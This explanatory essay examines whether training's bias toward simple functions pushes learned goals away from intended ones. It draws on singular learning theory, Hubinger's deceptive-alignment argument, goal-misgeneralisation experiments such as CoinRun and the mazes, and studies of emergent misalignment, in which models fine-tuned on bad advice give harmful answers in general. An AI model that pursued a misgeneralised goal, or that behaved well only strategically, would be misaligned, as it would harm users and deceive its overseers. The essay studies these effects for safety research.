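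Each network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got them all right, and was then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test half. Networks with the stronger preference for simple functions made far fewer mistakes than those with the weaker one when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

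Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the larger number of complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function of K bits has weight 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total weight. If the weight is instead 2^−0.9K, the 120-bit functions together outweigh the 20-bit ones by a factor of about a thousand.

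So training looks more like the weighted draw discussed earlier, with a preference for simplicity just strong enough to offset the number of complicated alternatives. It doesn't simply pick the shortest description, contrary to the fourth premise of the 2019 argument.

The results give some support to both sides of the dispute about goals. Across 1,000 runs from different starting points, the function that strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. A cleaning robot that leaves out the clause about carpets makes the same kind of mistake. But as the number of training inputs grew, the learned functions clustered around the target's complexity. Mingard and colleagues predicted this quite well by multiplying a function's starting weight by (1 − ε)^m, the survival chance from the Occam bound, where ε is the function's error rate.

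Similar patterns appeared in networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs, where complexity was measured by the critical sample ratio instead. Those systems were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence from them is that weaker simplicity bias went with worse performance, as it had in the small networks.

Mingard and colleagues wanted to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they say that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces. They also couldn't make the preference for simplicity much stronger than normal, so their experiment can't show what extra simplicity pressure would do, the question the commenter and the co-author disagreed about in 2019.

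A preference for simple functions helps only when the right answer is simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems usually don't have simple solutions, and that a simple solution which seems to work probably relies on superficial features of the training data. Whether "do what the owners want" is simple for a network presumably depends on what the network has already learned.

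### Weighing loss against volume

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes the trade-off between fit and simplicity more exactly. Suppose training has settled on some setting of the parameters. Around it is a region of settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to some power. That power is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC.

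In a model with two parameters that both matter, the LLC is 1, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the region a hundred times smaller. If one of the parameters has no effect on the loss, the LLC is 1/2, and the same change in ε makes the region only ten times smaller. With d parameters that all matter independently, the LLC is d/2. A real network's LLC is usually lower than this because many changes to the parameters don't affect its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that "simple" in this theory means a low LLC, not a small number of parameters.

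A Bayesian learner, which starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings and updates it on n examples, prefers regions where the following quantity is low:

```
free energy  ≈  n · loss  +  LLC · log n
```

The loss is averaged over examples, and the logarithm is natural. The formula closely resembles the two-part code, except that its complexity penalty grows slowly with the amount of data.

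Suppose a system that pursues a proxy has an LLC of 10, one that pursues the base objective has an LLC of 40, and the proxy's loss is higher by 0.01. The proxy is favoured until 0.01n exceeds 30 log n, at about 31,000 examples. If the two have the same loss, only the difference in LLC matters, and the odds in favour of the proxy are about n^30. *Patterning* (2026) describes this equal-loss case, which Watanabe calls *internal model selection*. Ten times as much data of the same kind multiplies the proxy's odds by 10^30, whereas under the two-part code, a proxy with the same training loss as the base objective kept a constant lead.

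Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected the LLC to description length by proving that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the best possible code for the data by the LLC times log n, plus smaller terms. The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true source of the data. In this code, a hypothesis has a short description if it takes up a large volume of parameter settings. The architecture therefore determines which hypotheses have short descriptions, and these are nearly the same hypotheses that randomly chosen parameters are likely to produce.

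Urdshals and colleagues also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters saved at many points during training. They rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding. Over a large part of training the relation was almost linear, with an R² of 0.98, but they left the remaining points out of the fit. Both the LLC and the required fineness rose during training, so some of the agreement may reflect that shared trend.

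Urdshals and colleagues note that the estimates depend on the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers. The theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't directly cover gradient descent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that researchers have mostly matched changes in the LLC to training events they already knew about, and have not yet predicted such an event.

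### Whether training runs end in the same place

If training strongly favours simple solutions, one might expect repeated runs to reach the same solution. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger lists evidence for and against this convergence.

His main example of runs that diverge is BERT, an early language model. Researchers trained many copies of it further on the same data. The copies did equally well on some tests but differed widely on others. Reinforcement learning is often even less predictable, and the same setup may learn a task in one run and almost nothing in the next.

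Hubinger puts *grokking* on the other side. A network trained on arithmetic first memorises the training problems and fails on new ones. Much later, it suddenly starts getting the new ones right because it has found the general procedure. Hubinger takes this to mean that the early part of the run didn't matter. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses singular learning theory to explain grokking in small networks. When two solutions have similar training loss, the difference in their free energy comes mostly from their LLCs, so the learner should eventually favour the one with the lower LLC. This can take a long time, and an engineer who stopped training as soon as the training score was perfect would be left with a network that had only memorised the answers.

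Hubinger's other evidence is earlier work by Mingard and colleagues. They found that gradient descent arrives at a given function about as often as one would by setting parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data. Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that training runs converge, but he takes both possibilities seriously and thinks the truth may lie in between.

If training works like weighted random sampling, separate runs can still produce different functions. In the 2025 experiments, networks trained on the same 64 inputs from different starting points learned many different functions, even though Mingard and colleagues could predict the overall spread of complexity and error. If goals work the same way, two identically trained systems might have different goals, and checking one wouldn't tell an engineer much about the other.

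### Why proxies might come first

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training in small steps may lead a network to learn proxies before it learns the training objective. For a cleaning robot, a model of how its actions affect dust is useful on its own, but a model of how dust relates to clean floors is useful only once the robot has the first model.

Suppose the robot scores 0 with neither model, 0.8 with the first alone, 0 with the second alone, and 0.9 with both. At the start, only the first model improves the score, so training produces a robot that collects dust. Adding the second model then raises the score by only 0.1, and it would not raise it at all if collecting dust already worked perfectly in every training house.

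If long training reaches the same solution from any starting point, the dust collector is a temporary stage and a problem only if engineers stop training too early. If the solution depends on the path training takes, the robot may keep the goal it formed first. Adding houses in which dust collection fails would help in both cases, because it increases the second model's advantage in training.

As Hubinger and colleagues say, the argument assumes that the robot's computation divides neatly into parts like these. It also seems weaker for a pretrained model, which may have learned how dust relates to cleanliness before anyone rewards it for cleaning.

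Neural networks do not always learn the simplest solution first. In the Pythia models, estimated complexity rose during training, which fits the idea that simple structure comes first. But in grokking, networks memorise answers before they learn the general procedure, even though the procedure has the shorter description.

### From simple functions to simple goals

The experiments on Boolean functions measure the complexity of a network's complete table of inputs and outputs. A goal, if the network has one, is only one part of the mechanism that produces this table.

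A system's function and its goal are connected, because the function includes what the system does on inputs that never came up in training. For example, a system that heads for the green arrow and one that heads for the end of the maze compute different functions over all possible mazes. If one of those functions takes up more volume in parameter space, training should tend to favour it and the corresponding goal.

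But a simple goal can lead to a function that looks extremely complicated. "Win at chess" is a short goal, yet a list of the best moves in millions of positions would show very little repetition. Lempel-Ziv complexity detects little besides repetition. It would rate the digits of π as nearly random, although a short program can print them. So the experiments show that networks are biased toward functions with fairly obvious regularities, but not that they are biased toward functions produced by short programs that run for a long time, such as a search for the best way to achieve a simple goal. A network with the bias shown in the experiments might well learn a few rules of thumb rather than become an optimizer with a one-line goal.

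That matters for the 2019 argument that pressure for compression would produce optimizers. It matters less if one assumes an optimizer and asks which goal it will have, but the measurements are even less informative about that question, because those 128-bit functions have no goals.

A commenter on an AI safety forum made a more basic criticism of talk about selection for simple goals, which is that the short description belongs to the whole learned optimizer and not just its goal. Parameter volume, similarly, belongs to a whole network. The commenter added that most short programs that behave in a given way aren't tidy optimizers with a separate goal, and that a goal with a very short description might seem stranger and more complicated to people than the intended one. The commenter considered it a toss-up whether the system would want to behave well or would only do so strategically.

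Singular learning theory allows a rough estimate of how much a simpler goal matters. Carlsmith estimated that a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters. If those parameters act independently of the rest, they add at most 25 to the network's local learning coefficient (LLC). After a trillion training examples, the network with the simpler goal therefore has an advantage of at most 25 times log 10^12, or about 690 units of free energy. If two networks have exactly the same loss, the odds are at most 10^300 to 1 in favour of the one with the simpler goal. But a loss just 0.0000000007 lower per example would be enough for the other network to cancel that advantage.

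Gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner, so neither figure describes a real training run. Still, the calculation shows how much depends on Hubinger's assumption that the competing systems differ only in their goals. Two trained networks will differ in many other ways, and a slightly better model of where dust collects could easily outweigh the advantage of having the shortest goal.

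## Experiments in which a simpler goal and the intended goal come apart

Researchers have trained agents in mazes and games much like Hubinger's green-arrow example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe their results in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

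### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on such levels, then moved the coin to random places it could reach. The agent still competently reached the end of the level but usually ignored the coin. The intended goal was to get the coin, but the agent behaved as if its goal was to move right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this case to explain goal misgeneralisation.

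An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so raw success rates are misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues didn't measure whether "move right" is the simpler goal. They say it appears to be easier for the agent to learn, and they give two reasons to expect this of proxies in general. A proxy may rely on features that the network learns more easily, or it may give the learner more frequent feedback. The second reason has little to do with description length. They suggest that more frequent feedback may explain another of their results, from an earlier version of the world with keys and chests. An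 agent trained where chests were plentiful went out of its way to collect every key when keys were plentiful instead, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in a corner of the screen.

The coin experiment therefore supports one part of the proxy argument, that several goals can fit the same data and training may produce the wrong one. It doesn't test whether training produced the wrong goal because that goal was shorter.

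When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and more randomisation increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Agents trained on these levels learned to find coins anywhere, including places where no coin had appeared in training.

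This last result is some of the best evidence that simplicity pressure can lead towards the base objective. The data also fit the goal "go to the last fifth of the level, then look for a coin", but that goal needs an extra clause, and the agents behaved as if training had dropped it. Again, though, nobody measured the lengths of the two goals, and recognising a coin may be easier for a network than tracking how far along the level it is.

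Maze experiments gave less clear results. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used an adversary to choose revealing mazes, saw something similar when they tested agents on 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. As the adversary improved, or as more training mazes had the cheese away from the corner, the agents found the cheese in a larger share of positions. An agent that finds the cheese in only some positions fits neither "go to the corner" nor "go to the cheese" very well. It looks more like the mix of proxies that length pressure ought to eliminate.

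### Colour against shape

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. If the designer wanted it to seek lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal. One possible explanation is that colour is simpler than shape, since the pixels contain colour directly while the network has to work out shape.

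Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in smaller mazes with the objects redrawn in pure colours, which cut the computing time for each agent from about 40 hours to about 40 minutes. They first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting parameters and the sequence of mazes. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of them preferred the line, while others still went to the gem.

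The likely explanation is the way computers store images. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. If it uses only the red grid, it can't detect a green line but can detect a yellow gem, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects and may choose the line because of its shape.

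To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures, trained another 100 agents and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured green over red explained a good part, but not all, of its choice between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, which may mean it had learned to look for lines and also favoured green.

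So the apparent preference for colour over shape depended on which colours the test used. The result also shows how hard it is to guess what is simple for a network. The network receives yellow, a single word in English, as two signals, red and green, either of which is enough to find the line. The goals "find what is bright in red" and "find what is bright in green" are presumably about equally short, and nothing in training separated them, so the random seed could determine which one the network learned.

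Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An engineer who trained and tested ten such agents would probably not see this preference, but an eleventh could still have it.

#### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about colour and shape in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, and most agents trained first on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent every pair from a larger set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. Shape affected which objects the agents pursued more than colour did. The cross was the most influential feature and the colour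 black the least. The two studies used different objects, mazes and image sizes, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Even so, the disagreement is another reason not to treat either feature as simpler in itself.

Each agent's choices mostly fit a single ranking of the objects. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, similar to a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

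Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when they were irrelevant to the second stage's reward. If both training objects shared a feature, agents valued the shared feature more and learned to value the new one less. Brown and Young could predict much of this using a model with only a few variables. In a simplified version, an agent's interest in an object is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape. Training makes the smallest change to the weights that raises the training object's sum to some level, say 10.

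An agent that trains on a blue cross therefore ends up with a weight of 5 for blue and 5 for crosses. If it next trains on a red cross, the weights for that object already sum to 5, because of the cross. Training splits the missing 5 equally between red and crosses, which raises red to 2.5 and crosses to 7.5 and leaves blue at 5. Given a choice between a blue ring and a red ring, the agent goes to the blue one, although its most recent training rewarded red. Reversing the order of the two stages would reverse the choice.

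In this model, training finds the goal nearest to what the agent already values, which need not be the goal with the shortest description. An extra preference for blue makes the final goal's description longer, but the second stage never rewards removing it. Distance from the starting point may also matter for language models, which learn a great deal before anyone tries to give them a particular goal.

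### Narrow training on bad advice

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect became known as *emergent misalignment*, and researchers later produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

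Anna Soligo, Ed Turner and colleagues tried to explain it in a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The behaviour one would expect from such data is "give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally". Training found something closer to "give harmful answers", which is the rival here. (All the examples were medical, so the base objective doesn't actually say what the model should do elsewhere. The narrow behaviour is what people expect, but the data don't require it.)

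Soligo and colleagues found it hard to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. They first mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. The general misalignment disappeared completely only when they reduced the bad advice to about a twelfth of the data, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

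The researchers succeeded with a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's, applied only to questions outside medicine. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A weaker penalty could suppress the general solution without replacing it. The model then passed the general test, but the general misbehaviour appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to its parameters.

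#### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues then compared the general and narrow solutions in three setups. One added a single fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and the other two trained small add-on matrices of different sizes. They measured two things:

- *Efficiency* is how low a loss a solution reaches on the training data for a given size of parameter change. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
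- *Stability* is how well a solution withstands disturbance. They mixed random noise into the learned parameters, and the narrow solution's loss rose faster in every setup.

They also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. The models went back to being generally misaligned. (Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow, but since the penalty pushes hard in that direction, this says little about which solution training prefers.)

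Neither measure is a description length, though both are related to one. Suppose one writes down the change in parameters, Δθ, in a code that gives short descriptions to small changes, according to a bell curve of width σ. Apart from a constant, the cost is

```
bits  ≈  ‖Δθ‖² / (2 σ² ln 2)
```

where ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the change. A solution that needs a change twice as large therefore costs four times as many bits. Stability matters because a stable solution tolerates coarser rounding, which shortens its description. On this reading, the general solution is simpler by both measures. But the measurements start from a pretrained model, so they concern the cost of a goal given a world model, K(g | W).

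Most arguments in this debate compare goals that score equally well in training, where simplicity breaks the tie. Here, however, the general solution scored better on the medical examples than the narrow one did, so training would favour it even without a preference for simplicity.

In the comments, a reader could see why a cartoonishly evil policy might be simpler, but not why it should be better at giving bad medical advice. Someone suggested in reply that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and that its mistakes incur a large loss. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the general model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. The narrow model gives it a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases, but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.001. Its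 average loss is 0.64 bits, twice that of the general model, even though it does better on 95% of the questions.

The reader wasn't convinced, because models are very good at telling whether something is medical. The reader suggested instead that a simpler policy has fewer parts to get right, so training reaches a good version of it sooner. That would make simplicity a cause of the better score. The reply had presented its explanation as a possibility to investigate, and the experiments in the update haven't settled either idea.

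#### Simple for a model that has read the internet

The narrow behaviour is the general behaviour plus a condition, "only if the question is medical". Training never tests this condition, and the model doesn't learn it, as with the cleaning robot's clause about carpets. To that extent, the experiment supports the view that simplicity pressure pushes learned objectives away from what people intended.

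But the general behaviour is easy to learn only because the model already has a compact representation of it. Soligo and colleagues point out that people don't normally put bad medical advice in the same category as praise for Hitler. They don't know why pretraining produces such a broad and efficient representation, and they regard this as the larger question. Another commenter noted that a different AI model had written the bad advice, following a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. It may well be easier for a model to learn to behave as if it had received that instruction than to learn a conditional rule. In this commenter's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only to people who supply a password.

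This explanation could also apply to good behaviour, though these experiments didn't test that. If pretraining also gave the model a compact representation of being helpful and honest, narrow training on good examples might generalise just as widely, and the same pressure towards simplicity would then push towards the intended goal.

### Newer tests of the explanation

By 2026 Soligo, Turner and colleagues had turned the update into a conference paper. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise that paper as showing, through measures of efficiency and stability, that the general solution is much easier to reach. They then tried to reach a less harmful solution without adding a penalty, by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps.

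A comparison of training runs found no clear case in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions than another. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank with more test questions. This null result fits the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid, although the comparison covered only one model and dataset. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or they may have reached different ones that were all generally misaligned.

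They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers made the models misbehave in general, and the most upvoted answers did too, though to a lesser extent. It's hard to see how good chemistry answers could teach a model that it should be harmful. Some emergent misalignment may therefore come from the model losing part of its earlier safety training rather than from learning a simple bad goal.

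Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the idea of a single general solution. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the misbehaviour fades with distance from the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal representation was from the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with close to zero before fine-tuning.

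The format of the examples also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote the same bad content as either conversational advice or code. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on the usual test questions, most of which are conversational. A goal like "be harmful" should not depend on the format of the examples.

Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets changed in nearly the same internal direction, with similarities mostly above 0.8 (where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. In their tests, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, while removing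 the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

These results weaken the claim that one short, general description of misbehaviour explains every case. They are compatible with the more modest claim that training leaves out conditions the data never test, but only for questions that the model represents much like the training examples. The scores are also uncertain, because another AI model judged the answers and its ratings correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with human judges' ratings.

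*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests a different way pretraining could determine what is simple. A model may already contain several policies, each for different circumstances, and fine-tuning may change which one it uses without altering any of them. Learning a new goal would then take roughly as much information as selecting an existing policy, however complicated that policy is. The paper demonstrates this in deliberately artificial models, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

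*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports a wider test of penalties on moving away from the original model. A KL penalty reduced general misalignment by about 95%, but it also prevented models from learning the harder levels of a task whose rules differ a lot from what the model would normally assume. The penalty favours behaviour close to the model's existing behaviour. That helps when the existing behaviour is good and the new data are bad, but it would hinder engineers trying to teach an intended goal to a model that started far from it. The paper concludes that mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the training data is currently the better defence, which in effect makes the data more varied.

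### From behaviour to goals

The goals attributed to the agents so far are guesses based on their behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that even "move right" was an uncertain description of the CoinRun agent's goal. During training, the coin always lay next to a wall at the end of the level, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. They tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it passed straight through and kept going right.

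However, the agent's network has two outputs. One chooses actions, and the other, the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come and guides learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The agent may therefore not have a single goal, since its actions fit the goal of moving right while the critic's estimates fit the goal of being at the wall.

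Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a system has a goal. The test compares how probable the system's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable the same path would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the estimated probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was above 99.9% for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and less than 7% for a path on which the agent got stuck. The method requires a list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, and they say it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

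Even a high score on this test shows only how a system behaves. A reflex such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would also produce an efficient path to the end of a CoinRun level, without search or any representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimizers. Brown and Young's orderly preferences could also arise without planning, in a network that reacts more strongly to crosses than to rings. The fine-tuned language models may have changed their style of answering without acquiring a goal.

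Testing in more situations helps only to a limited extent, because some goals may differ only in situations that nobody has thought to test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in a lemma that if two goals are indistinguishable in training but diverge sharply in some new situation, there is a highly capable agent, with a correct model of the world, that behaves perfectly in training and badly in the new situation.

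These experiments also did not measure the description length of the goals. Marty and colleagues estimated description length in their study of coloured digits, but for image features. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) used a more literal measure, but applied it to two ways a network might make predictions: memorising the training tasks or using a general rule. It took the complexity of each to be the size of a compressed program that carries it out. In one set of experiments the two programs were about the same size, yet networks trained on only a few tasks clearly favoured memorising. The length of a program that a person writes may therefore be a poor guide to what is simple for a network.

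A version of CoinRun could test the disputed premise more directly. Researchers could keep "move right" as the rival goal and complicate the intended goal in steps, for instance by rewarding the coin only when it matches the colour of a door, and then only when the number of monsters is also even. If the crossover formula is right, each added condition should increase the number of levels distinguishing the two goals that an agent needs before it stops just running right. The increase should match the extra description length, though checking this would require a way to measure that length in the network's own encoding.
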